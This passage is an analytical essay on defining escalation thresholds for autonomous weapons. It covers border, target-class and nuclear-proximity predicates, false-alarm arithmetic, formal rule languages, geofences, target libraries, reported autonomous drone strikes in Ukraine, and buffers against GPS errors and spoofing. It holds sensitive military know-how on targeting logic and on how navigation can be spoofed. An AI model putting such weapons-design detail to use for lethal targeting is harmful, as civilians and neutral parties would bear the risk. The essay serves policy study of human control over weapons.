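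The court held that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and so rejected the argument by the government's defenders that the passengers would soon die anyway. It also rejected the idea that people who board a plane consent to its destruction. It doubted that a minister would have reliable facts to act on, since people on the ground can rarely be certain what is happening in a cockpit, and passengers might still overpower the hijackers. The dignity objection didn't apply to an aircraft that carried only attackers or nobody at all.

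In a second decision, in March 2013, the court ruled that only the full cabinet may decide to deploy the armed forces in a disaster affecting several states, even in an emergency. The 2005 law had let the defense minister decide, in agreement with the interior minister, when the cabinet couldn't meet in time. The constitution gives this decision to the federal government, which the judges took to mean the cabinet as a body. An airliner at 800 kilometers an hour covers 200 kilometers in the fifteen minutes that ministers might need to join a call. The court accepted that delay, whereas Eisenhower and Bush had gained speed by letting individual officers decide.

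Other countries have chosen differently. Russia's 2006 counterterrorism law permits the armed forces to destroy a hijacked aircraft when other measures have failed and lives are in danger. Poland had a similar law until its constitutional court struck it down in 2008. Better sensors would settle questions of fact, but not these disagreements about values. An army can't treat the threshold for killing hostages as a technical setting, because a threshold that is lawful in one country may be unconstitutional in another.

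### Drones without passengers

The German court's main objection does not apply to drones, which carry no passengers, and governments have moved quickly to allow their forces to shoot them down. In January 2025, Germany's cabinet proposed letting the armed forces shoot down dangerous drones. In September, after Russian drones had entered Polish and Lithuanian airspace, Lithuania's parliament allowed the army to shoot down any drone that violated the country's airspace. In October, Germany's next cabinet approved a bill giving the federal police the power to shoot down dangerous drones.

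Lithuania's condition is easier to program than Eisenhower's definition of an attack because it depends on whether the drone is inside the border, and nobody has to infer what its operator intends. The rule therefore also covers smugglers' and hobbyists' drones, which is tolerable mainly because a mistake destroys a machine. Wreckage and stray missiles can still kill people below, so even this rule needs limits on where crews may fire.

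The drone rule also depends on knowing that nobody is aboard the aircraft. The Patriot's software got this wrong in 2003, as did an Iranian crew with a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. A machine should therefore use the drone rule only when it has positive evidence that the target is uncrewed, and otherwise apply the rule for aircraft with people aboard.

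## Whether an escalatory action can be defined for a machine

Software can check location, as Lithuania's drone rule requires, and other features of a planned strike, such as the type of target, the weapon and the expected damage. But it can't check whether the strike will escalate the conflict, because that depends on how the adversary sees it.

Two actions with the same features can look very different to the people involved. *Dangerous Thresholds* gives an example from the Vietnam War. North Vietnamese forces used Laotian and Cambodian territory extensively before American forces launched major operations there, yet many people, including Americans, saw the American operations as a significant escalation. A program that checked only for border crossings would have treated the two sides alike. In the First World War, by contrast, the Allies used gas after Germany had introduced it, and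 neither side seems to have regarded the Allied response as much of a further escalation.

The adversary may also be wrong about the facts. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) describes American exercises with B-1B bombers around the Korean Peninsula in 2017. The B-1B lost its nuclear mission in 1994, and the United States later modified the aircraft so they couldn't carry nuclear weapons. North Korea nevertheless called one exercise a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". If North Korea meant this, a program that correctly classified the bombers as non-nuclear would have missed that North Korea saw them as nuclear.

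Whether an action escalates depends on both its features and the adversary's beliefs, and the machine has only the features. Commanders could try to supply the beliefs by listing the adversary's red lines in advance, but such a list is least reliable early in a crisis, when it matters most. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) find some indication that crises are most volatile in their early stages, because the parties often don't yet understand each other's red lines or how the other will perceive their actions. A force should therefore start with strict thresholds and relax them as it learns more.

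### Limits that both sides can see

The strategist Thomas Schelling offered a partial solution in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that opponents who can't negotiate may still settle on limits they both recognize, and that sharp limits work best. In the extracts on the Isegoria blog page *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he compares using no nuclear weapons with using some. Once some are allowed, it is hard to justify stopping at ten rather than eleven or twenty, a problem that a limit of none avoids. Schelling saw "a kind of virginity" in such all-or-none distinctions. He also considered national boundaries distinctive, especially those that follow a river, such as the Yalu boundary between North Korea and Manchuria.

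Sharp limits also suit software, because a program can test whether a point is north of the Yalu without modeling what Chinese leaders think. But a cap of five strikes an hour marks only a difference of degree, and an enemy has no particular reason to see the sixth strike as different from the fifth. Approval thresholds therefore suit lines that the enemy cares about better than caps do.

Herman Kahn's 1965 escalation ladder looks more promising as a basis for code. It has 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to all-out nuclear war. A programmer could assign each action to a rung and require approval for anything above the highest rung reached so far. But some rungs, such as a hardening of positions, describe a political situation that no drone could detect. The order of the rungs is also one American analyst's judgment, which an adversary may not share. A coded ranking can also become outdated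 as thresholds move. A RAND report that reproduces the ladder describes how Russia, China and Iran have used measures short of war to stretch American thresholds.

The ladder can also miss escalation that builds up from ordinary operations. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) argues that pressure to use nuclear weapons could arise naturally in land, naval or air warfare, without an accident or a deliberate choice. For example, an air force might destroy radars one by one to protect its bombers and leave the enemy's nuclear forces blind, even though each strike was on the same rung as the one before. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982) says that leaders have to recognize such pressures to guard against them. For a machine to recognize them, somebody has to identify the dangerous combinations of targets beforehand.

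### Three rules in code

A predicate is a test that returns true or false. For each planned action *a*, the border squadron's software could evaluate three predicates and request approval if any of them is true.

| Rule | True if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Border | path(*a*) ∪ blast(*a*) ⊄ *H* | Any part of the weapon's path or blast lies outside the permitted area *H* |
| New class | class(*a*) ∉ *C* | The action belongs to a class that no person has yet added to the approved set *C* |
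| Nuclear | type(*a*) ∈ *D*, or dist(*a*, *n*) ≤ *r* for some *n* ∈ *N* | The target is of a type on list *D*, or lies within distance *r* of a site on list *N* |

A cheap processor can evaluate all three almost instantly. The hard part is deciding what belongs in *H*, *C*, *D* and *N*.

### Strikes across a border

Suppose both countries claim a strip of land three kilometers wide. If *H* includes the strip, the drones can strike there without permission, and the neighbor will see the strikes as attacks on its own territory. If *H* leaves the strip out, the drones need permission to defend land that their own government claims. Leaving it out is safer, but a government may worry that doing so looks like a concession. It could avoid this by defining *H* as the area where drones may act alone, without reference to who owns the land.

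Ships create a different problem because they take their nationality with them. If a neutral country's patrol boat is inside *H*, the border predicate is false, but sinking the boat could bring another state into the war. The rule therefore needs to check a ship's nationality as well as its position. Crews can switch off their transponders or broadcast a false identity, so a ship of uncertain nationality should also need approval.

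A missile can start and finish inside *H* and still cross a third country on the way, so the predicate tests the whole path. States control their airspace, but no treaty specifies where airspace ends and outer space begins. The programmer therefore has to choose the altitude below which an overflight counts. A cautious programmer would count overflights at any altitude, because a ballistic missile may pass far above a neutral country whose radar operators see only that something is coming toward them.

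A rule that tests whether an action crosses a border doesn't fit jamming, because a radio signal fades with distance rather than stopping at a line. The rule could instead set a maximum signal strength at the border.

With these repairs and a margin for error in the drone's position, software can check the border rule quite well. The remaining choices are political, and a government can make them before a crisis starts.

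### First attacks on a new class of target

The second rule depends on how narrow the target classes are. With ten broad classes, such as vehicles and buildings, the squadron needs at most ten approvals in the whole war, but permission to strike a supply truck also covers a mobile missile launcher. With 500 classes, the launcher needs its own approval, but so does each model of truck, and officers would soon approve these requests without reading them. The best list has narrow classes for targets the adversary is likely to be sensitive about and broad ones for the rest.

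Engineers who train image-recognition software will tend to define classes by what a camera can distinguish. That could put two bridges in the same class even if, to the enemy, one is a minor crossing and the other is the only road out of the capital. People who study the adversary should therefore write the list of classes, and the engineers should report which of its distinctions the sensors can make.

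The target alone isn't enough to define a class. NATO's 1995 Tomahawk strike in Bosnia used a weapon new to the conflict against a familiar type of target. If a class combines target, weapon and zone, then 20 types of target, six weapons and four zones produce 480 classes. Most would never come up, so the number of requests would probably stay manageable.

The rule is also weak because it applies only once per class. The squadron needs approval for its first strike on a bridge but not for the next forty. Schelling similarly asked whether, after a first nuclear strike on a unique and important target, planners would find it easier to justify a second and a third. Each approval could instead cover a limited number of strikes in the class. The approved set *C* should also reset to empty after a ceasefire, when a strike that was routine a week earlier could restart the war.

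It would be unwise to let an enemy attack on one class of targets automatically authorize a machine to strike the same class. Some commanders may want this rule because a reply in kind may seem unremarkable, as answering gas with gas did. But if the software misclassified an accidental fire at a power station as an attack, it would add enemy power stations to the list of targets it may strike without human approval.

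### Engagements near nuclear forces

The third rule is easiest to apply to fixed sites such as missile silos, submarine bases and large early-warning radars, because analysts can put them on list *N* and choose a protective distance.

Mobile launchers are much harder to identify as nuclear or conventional. China has nuclear and conventional versions of its DF-21 missile, and its DF-26 can carry either kind of warhead. Acton explains that warheads are small and usually hidden inside a missile, a bunker or a vehicle. The most reliable way to identify one is to track the missile continuously from the moment a crew loads it. That would be very difficult in wartime against an enemy using camouflage and decoys.

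Experienced analysts with good photographs have mistaken nuclear weapons for conventional ones. In 1962 the CIA correctly identified conventional cruise missiles at four sites in Cuba. The Soviet Union had also sent a nuclear version with a nearly identical airframe, still in crates, and the analysts assumed those missiles were conventional too. In 1978 the United States couldn't tell whether MiG-23 aircraft in Cuba were the export model or one with a nuclear role. Officials were discussing the problem in November and didn't have an answer until the following February, when Cuba published clear photographs, whereas a drone may have only seconds to make a similar identification.

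Perceiving an escalation that hasn't happened is also dangerous. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. That belief helped cause an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one.

One way to avoid identifying the warhead is to protect the area where the launchers operate. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty limited Soviet mobile missiles to deployment areas of 125,000 square kilometers, the area of a circle with a radius of 200 kilometers. A protective zone of that size around a single garrison would be nearly as large as England, and much of the ordinary fighting in a war could take place inside it. The zone might still be too small, since Acton notes that Chinese missiles travel much farther than 200 kilometers on exercises.

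The type of launcher is a better proxy. If list *D* contains every DF-21 and DF-26, the software only has to recognize the launcher, and a person considers what it might be carrying. Acton similarly recommends that the US defense secretary require a formal assessment of escalation risks when officials decide whether to authorize strikes with or against such ambiguous weapons. The drawback is that conventional missiles of these types also gain some protection, because attacking them takes longer.

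Escalatory strikes on command systems are harder still to define because of entanglement. This is the intermingling of nuclear and conventional forces, including communications, radars and satellites that serve both. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attack" for a conventional strike on such a system that is meant only to weaken the enemy's conventional forces. The strike also degrades the enemy's control of its nuclear weapons, and the enemy may think that this was the purpose.

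New weapons can change what an existing system is used for. Russian early-warning satellites may have played no part in conventional operations so far, but they are probably the best existing means of detecting launches of long-range gliding missiles. If the United States deployed conventional versions of these missiles, it would have a reason to attack the satellites in a conventional war. Analysts would therefore need to review list *N* whenever either side fielded a new weapon, even if nothing on the list had moved.

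How a strike is interpreted also depends on what has already happened. According to the Russian view in Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, Moscow might interpret the loss of its early-warning satellites as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and begin preparing to launch its long-range missiles. It would probably not launch them until ground radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed. A conventional strike on one of those radars would therefore be far more dangerous after the satellites had failed. The nuclear predicate therefore has to take earlier losses into account. It could keep a running count of the enemy's lost warning systems, whatever the cause, and require more senior approval as the count rises.

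Some analysts consider entanglement less dangerous. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that states have attacked systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. In June 2025, for example, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. The paper also suggests that entanglement may even deter attacks, because leaders may decide that striking such systems is too risky. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese perspective in *Entanglement*, think the risks are real and growing but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe.

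These are good reasons not to ban such strikes, but weaker reasons to let a machine choose them. Entanglement deters an attacker only if the attacker knows what it is about to hit, so it won't prevent a strike by a drone that mistakes a nuclear launcher for a conventional one.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose an army nevertheless trains software to estimate which targets are related to nuclear forces. One candidate target in 200 really is. The checker is 95 percent sensitive, so it flags 95 percent of these, and it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. These figures are illustrative. Among 20,000 candidates, the results would be:

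| | Nuclear-related | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 995 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 18,905 | 18,910 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,090 flags, about 9 percent, are correct, so most of the flags an officer reviews will be false alarms. One real case in 20 also goes unflagged, which amounts to one miss per 4,000 candidate targets. Over 1,000 candidates, the chance of missing at least one real case is about 22 percent.

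The army could make the checker more cautious. If it flagged 99 percent of the real cases and 20 percent of the others, it would miss only one of the hundred real cases. But it would produce 4,079 flags, only about 2 percent of them correct, and a person would have to review a fifth of all targets.

Whether the checker is good enough depends on how harmful a miss would be. The odds are 3,781 to 1 that an unflagged target in the table is harmless. If a person's review would always catch the mistake, reviewing the unflagged targets too is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than 3,781 times as bad as an unnecessary request. Many people would consider accidentally destroying a nuclear launcher worse than that. On that view, the software shouldn't clear any target that could plausibly be nuclear.

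The list of launcher types avoids most of this trouble. If a quarter of the launchers on the list carried nuclear warheads, flagging every launcher would be right 25 percent of the time, and software that recognized them all would miss none of the nuclear-armed ones. It would also produce few requests, because armies have far fewer missile launchers than trucks.

A sensitivity of 95 percent is also optimistic in a war. Engineers measure it on the examples they have, which leave out what the enemy has hidden. The CIA's analysts completely missed the nuclear version of the cruise missile in Cuba, so their sensitivity for that weapon was zero.

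### Rules of engagement in formal logic

Engineers have several ways to write such rules precisely. Deontic logic deals with what an agent must, may or must not do. Temporal logic deals with order and timing. Suppose the squadron may strike across the border only if an officer has approved that particular strike in the last ten minutes:

□ (Strike(*a*) ∧ Border(*a*) → ◆≤₁₀ Approve(*a*))

The square means "at all times", and the diamond means "at some moment in the past ten minutes". The software can check this rule by keeping a log of the last ten minutes.

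Formal rules are useful partly because they can reveal contradictions before anyone deploys the system. An order that forbids crossing the border may conflict with one that requires drones to protect friendly troops, some of whom are on the other side. A lieutenant would notice the conflict when it arose, but a programmer has to decide in advance which order takes priority. Checking the rules for contradictions can't show whether the border on the map is the one the neighboring state cares about.

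The best-known proposal for weapons is American roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". As Musandu (2014) describes it, the governor restrains lethal responses that the rest of the system has generated. Musandu objects that a finite set of constraints can't cover every situation and that the governor could block many legitimate attacks. The first objection is serious for an approval threshold, because an action that no constraint covers would go ahead. The second matters less, because a blocked attack would only lead to a request for approval.

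Musandu's alternative converts sensor data into a coded key that activates one of several switching rules. One rule blocks attacks that the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid. Another has the system invite a human operator to carry out an attack that isn't forbidden, and a third allows a preprogrammed attack. If a key activates more than one rule, the system cancels the resulting actions and waits for new data, which is a sensible default. However, the key already labels the target as hostile, friendly or neutral, so the hardest judgment comes before the rules apply. A fourth rule is a tripwire that has the weapon attack an aggressor or "their supporting structures", which could easily be across a border.

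Civilian engineers have worked on the same problem for self-driving cars. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a 2025 survey of automated driving, describes a method by McLachlan and colleagues that rewrites traffic law first as structured English and then as true-or-false logic. Legal experts can check the result at each stage. Encoding a whole traffic code is hard work, so researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for highways. Even so, traffic law is an easier subject than escalation because it is public and applies to every driver, whereas an enemy hasn't agreed to the squadron's rules and probably hasn't seen them.

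*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, lists 565 possible risks of autonomous systems, each phrased as a question. Officials can turn a question into a contract requirement that begins "The system shall" and then test whether the product meets it. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen warn that policies full of subjective and poorly defined terms are open to conflicting interpretations. "Escalatory" is such a term. A contractor could not test a drone against "shall not escalate", but could test it against "shall not release a weapon outside area *H*".

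Recent systems still have difficulty defining escalation. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model ten rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint. One forbids pursuit outside the perimeter without authorization, which ordinary code could check. Four others depend on someone's intent or on whether a threat is real. Another requires the system to identify unknown people and vehicles "before escalation", without defining escalation. A language model called JudgeLLM helps check compliance, so the meaning of these terms depends on how it interprets them. Jensen and colleagues found that models often gave different answers when asked the same escalation question again, which makes a model a poor final check. The tenth rule is better because it limits the system to monitoring when intent is ambiguous.

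*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design. A planner writes a mission order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with fixed rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice required. Separate hardware on the aircraft checks each maneuver against these rules, even without a radio link. The system can allow an act, refuse it or refer it to a named commander, and certain kinds of engagement can require approval from several officers. The machine's authority ends at the plan's limits on area, time and type of target.

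This is close to what the squadron needs, and it relies on features that software can check. But the worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and the designers leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Their design can enforce a commander's definition of a dangerous action only after someone has written it.

### The computability objection

A more fundamental objection is that no computer could apply such rules correctly in every case. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes an engineer of doubtful loyalty who installs software for a railway switch. A robot has her complete code and must release her only if the software will never send a train toward workers on a closed track. The correct choice exists and the robot has all the information, but no algorithm can choose correctly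 for every possible program.

The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program *A* could always answer this question. A programmer could then write *B*, which uses *A* to predict whether a program will stop when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. When *B* is given its own code, it runs forever if *A* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *A* predicts that it won't. *A* is therefore wrong about *B*, so *A* cannot exist. Englert and colleagues extend the argument to whether a program will ever carry out a particular instruction, even when the program is sure to finish quickly.

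For weapons, this means that no universal test can tell whether any given control program will ever order a strike across a border. But an army doesn't need to predict what the planning software will do if it runs the border predicate immediately before every weapon release. The predicate always finishes because it checks one planned strike, with a finite path and a finite map.

An army can also refuse software that it can't verify. Englert and colleagues accept that simple criteria can settle some cases. For instance, a Pascal program that avoids certain kinds of loop and jump is sure to stop. Such a test rejects many harmless programs, but that is acceptable if the alternative is to trust a dangerous one. Englert and colleagues also don't claim that a human guard could solve the railway problem.

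The general reply is that a conservative approximation is enough, which works well for questions about programs but less well for escalation. Under such an approximation, the rule is safe as long as the software flags every action that would escalate, even if it also flags many harmless ones. When the question is about a program, engineers can sometimes prove that the flagged set is large enough, because the code is fixed. But whether an action escalates depends on the adversary's beliefs, so the only set certain to include every escalatory action is the set of all actions, and a weapon that needs approval for everything isn't autonomous. A faster or cleverer computer wouldn't solve this, because the obstacle is missing knowledge about the adversary.

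### What to leave to people

The three rules therefore divide into parts that need different treatment.

| Question about a planned strike | Can software answer it? | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Does it leave the permitted area? | Yes, within the limits of its sensors | A map, including a decision on disputed land |
| Is this combination of target, weapon and zone new? | Yes, if it can recognize the target | Classes that reflect the adversary's concerns |
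| Could the target carry a nuclear warhead? | By proxy, from the type of launcher | A list of ambiguous types |
| Could it weaken nuclear command or warning? | By proxy, from known sites and a count of losses | Intelligence on shared systems, which will be incomplete |
| Does the target show hostile intent? | Only in narrow cases, such as incoming fire | An officer's judgment |
| Will the adversary see it as escalation? | No | An officer's judgment |

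An officer can also get the last question wrong, as NATO's planners did with the Tomahawks, but unlike the drone, she can consider a diplomatic message from that morning or ask a colleague who knows the country. A request for approval should therefore state which predicate was true and what the software couldn't establish, such as "Possible DF-26, warhead unknown." This gives her something to investigate, which a general warning of high escalation risk would not.

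Designers will fail to list some escalatory actions, and the machine's tests for escalation will all miss them. A numerical cap helps because it can count every weapon release, whatever the target. The number itself means little to the enemy, but a cap of five strikes brings in a person after the fifth, even if nobody foresaw the danger.

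## Geofences and target libraries

Before takeoff, someone loads two files into each of the squadron's drones. One is a geofence, a boundary stored in software outside which a system may not move or attack. The other is a target library, the stored signatures or object types that the system may attack. The border rule and the list of target classes affect a drone only through these files, and their effect depends on how accurately its sensors can measure its location and identify what is in front of it.

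### One engagement check

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a vehicle two kilometers inside the border. The software might go through these steps, holding fire if any of them fails:

1. **Position.** The software estimates where the drone and the vehicle are, and tests whether the weapon's path and blast stay inside the boundary. To test a single point, it can draw a straight line outward from the point and count how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means that the point is inside.
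2. **Time.** It compares its clock with the hours in the order. Permission that expired at 14:00 doesn't cover a strike at 14:01.
3. **Target match.** It compares the sensor's data with the library and finds the closest entry, say "armored vehicle".
4. **Confidence.** The match comes with a score, say 0.93, which has to reach a minimum that the commander has set, say 0.90.
5. **Release or abort.** The drone and the vehicle have both moved by now, so the software repeats the earlier checks with fresh data. It also checks the strike count, and then either fires or holds fire and asks for approval.

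The share of matches scored 0.93 that are correct depends on how engineers have calibrated the software and on how common real targets are in the area, so it may not be 93%.

A tight geofence can reduce the number of false matches. If the software misclassifies one in 100 farm trucks as armor, an area with 300 farm trucks will produce about three false matches. In an area with 20 trucks, the chance of at least one is about 18 percent. A short time limit also helps, because civilians can enter an area that was empty when the drone took off.

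### What existing weapons check

Weapons made checks of this kind long before they contained AI. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes a description saying that the Harpy NG attacks enemy radars within an area that people have chosen and can stay in the air for up to nine hours. In that time, a crew could park a mobile radar beside a hospital. A radar that serves the enemy's nuclear warning system could also match the target library, unless its signals differ from those in the library.

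The Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend ships against missiles at close range, use no AI. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that operators set limits on an object's speed and angle of approach, and the gun engages any object within those limits, including friendly targets.

Naval mines are older still. In 1939 Germany laid mines that reacted to the magnetic field of a steel hull, and Britain responded by fitting ships with electric cables that reduced the field. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR mine released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine, but did not respond to surface ships.

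Older anti-ship missiles home in on a suitable radar echo near where their users expect the target to be. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine jets fired two Exocet missiles at a British fleet. The warships launched clouds of metal strips as decoys, and the missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters. Norway's newer Naval Strike Missile compares an infrared image with stored data on ships, so its users can aim it at a particular type of ship.

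| Weapon | What its settings limit | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy NG | Area, type of target, flight time | Which radar it attacks, and who is nearby by then |
| Phalanx and Goalkeeper | Speed and angle of approach | Whether the object is friendly |
| CAPTOR mine | Location, sound of a submarine | Whose submarine it is |
| Naval Strike Missile | Area, type of ship | Nationality, if several navies use that type |

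Like most existing limits, these settings restrict what a weapon attacks and where, but not the rate of attack.

### Signatures and learned classifiers

An entry in a radar library might consist of two ranges, one for the radio frequency *f* and one for the time *T* between pulses:

9.3 GHz ≤ *f* ≤ 9.5 GHz and 900 µs ≤ *T* ≤ 1,100 µs

These values are illustrative. Civilian ships commonly use radars at about 9.4 GHz, so a weapon with this entry could attack a fishing boat. An officer can see this problem before launch and narrow the ranges or keep the weapon away from the coast.

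With a learned classifier, by contrast, engineers supply many labeled pictures, and training adjusts millions of numbers until the software gives high scores to tanks and low scores to everything else. A minimum score of 0.90 still sets a boundary between images that pass and images that fail, but nobody can work out where that boundary lies by reading the numbers, so engineers can only test images one at a time.

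Testing gives a statistical estimate of how often false matches occur. If 3,000 pictures of farm trucks produce no false match, the true false-match rate for similar pictures is below about one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. That result doesn't cover trucks under snow or carrying pipes if the test set had none. Boulanin and colleagues consider unpredictability a particular concern when machine learning controls target selection.

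Still, an army has good reasons to use classifiers. Nobody can write down by hand all the pixel patterns that a half-hidden tank might produce when seen from above. An enemy who knows what is in a signature library can also evade it easily, for example by switching off a radar. And a readable entry offers no protection if nobody reviews it critically, as the Patriot's overly broad missile criteria showed in 2003.

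A sensible compromise is to let a classifier find possible targets and then apply limits that people can read, such as a maximum length, a minimum temperature and a permitted area. The system can then attack a misclassified object only if it also meets these simpler limits.

Neither geofences nor target libraries can establish whether an attack is lawful. Boulanin and colleagues point out that people and objects can quickly gain or lose legal protection while their technical characteristics stay the same. For example, a tank still matches its entry in a target library while its crew is climbing out to surrender.

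Recognition software is already in use at the front. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they use Bumblebee drones, made by Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), the software helps the drone pick out a specific target from a stored set and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot.

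### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* published drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of a Ukrainian test in which the drones' search area was nearly their only limit. He spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometers to a chosen part of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The flight took about ten minutes, according to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, and the drones then searched for targets and attacked without an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

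The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. The unit later flew piloted drones over the area and, according to Kokhanovskyy, found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Almost all of this depends on one man, who sells drones. He said he wasn't at the test, according to Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that nobody has published video or other direct evidence of the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and adds that Kyiv hasn't confirmed it.

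The inspection afterward is weak evidence even if it happened as he described, because artillery or piloted drones could have killed soldiers in the same contested area. A Ukrainian developer did publicly describe such a test, but the evidence does not establish that the ten drones killed anyone.

If his account is right, the software did not protect wounded soldiers or civilians inside the area, and nobody could call off an attack. But if each quadcopter could attack only once, launching ten still allowed at most ten attacks. Commanders can limit the number of attacks by single-use weapons without any software, by launching fewer of them.

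Kokhanovskyy said the test never led to wider use. He blamed a defense ministry rule against full autonomy in the final stage of an attack and said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian case has more physical evidence. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* reported in August that the drone responsible had chosen its final target by itself. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of plywood, aluminum tubing and foam.

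Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could view the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of targets it was trained to attack. An operator apparently sent the drone toward the gas station, and the software was then supposed to find the propane tanks.

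The attack and the three deaths are well established. So is the hardware, because reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from pictures, according to The Insider. What the fatal drone's software did is less certain. That drone's wreckage doesn't appear in the newspaper's article, and The Insider describes the computers as coming from other drones. The findings about the code come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine has an interest in the story.

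The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone at the end. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an operator either. The code with the target types does suggest that the drone selected its own target, so outside experts most need to examine that code.

The suspicion predated the deaths. On July 1 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, described a Molniya drone that had hit a Ukrainian site with only a camera and a computer on board. He had previously seen this only on another Russian drone, the V2U, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. By July 3 he reported mass use of such drones in Zaporizhzhia. They can carry up to five kilograms of explosives for 30 to 60 kilometers, depending on the version, according to 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні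 дрони "Молния" з ШІ*.

According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching the propane tanks. If so, the three people died because of a flying error rather than a false match, and a perfect target library wouldn't have saved them. A library limits what a weapon aims at, but the weapon can come down anywhere along its route. The people who sent the drone toward a gas station in a city had already accepted most of that risk.

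Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, observes that the operators selected a category of target rather than a specific victim. He argues that once jamming cuts a drone off, only the choices people made before launch bear on their liability. With a drone like the Molniya, which had no communications link, the operators' only control is the stored area and the list of target types.

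### Position errors and the width of a buffer

Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. A jammed receiver usually loses its position, so the software can detect the problem and hold fire. Good spoofing is harder to detect because the receiver still reports a precise position, even though it is wrong.

In 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys misled the navigation system of a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent, by sending false GPS signals slightly stronger than the real ones. The instruments showed a drift that wasn't happening, and when the crew corrected for it, the yacht left its planned route without setting off an alarm. A drone could cross a border in the same way while its software still showed it on its own side.

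The usual protection is to make a second estimate of the drone's position without satellites, using motion sensors or comparing the camera's view with stored terrain images. If the two estimates differ by more than a set distance, the drone should hold fire.

Ordinary errors also matter, so a border rule needs a buffer, a strip inside the border where the drones may not strike without approval. Its width depends on how far off the position estimates can be and how far the weapon's fragments fly. Suppose three independent errors, measured at right angles to the border, have standard deviations of 5 meters for the drone's position, 8 meters for the vehicle's position relative to the drone, and 3 meters for the map. These figures are illustrative. The combined standard deviation is

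σ = √(5² + 8² + 3²) ≈ 9.9 meters

For normally distributed errors, the chance of being off by more than 3.09σ toward the border is one in 1,000. If dangerous fragments fly up to 50 meters, the buffer is

*B* = 3.09 × 9.9 + 50 ≈ 81 meters

Suppose jamming starts and the drone flies on at 150 kilometers an hour, navigating by its motion sensors. If the sensors add a position error with a standard deviation of 2 percent of the distance flown, the buffer has to grow quickly.

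| Time since the last satellite fix | Distance flown | Combined standard deviation | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 km | 10 m | 81 m |
| 1 minute | 2.5 km | 51 m | 208 m |
| 5 minutes | 12.5 km | 250 m | 823 m |
| 10 minutes | 25 km | 500 m | 1,595 m |

The software should widen the buffer as the position estimate becomes less certain, because a fixed buffer of 81 meters would be far too narrow after ten minutes of jamming and one of 1,595 meters would be needlessly wide on a normal day. The one-in-1,000 risk applies to each strike at the buffer's edge, so over 200 such strikes, the chance that at least one sends fragments across the border is about 18 percent.

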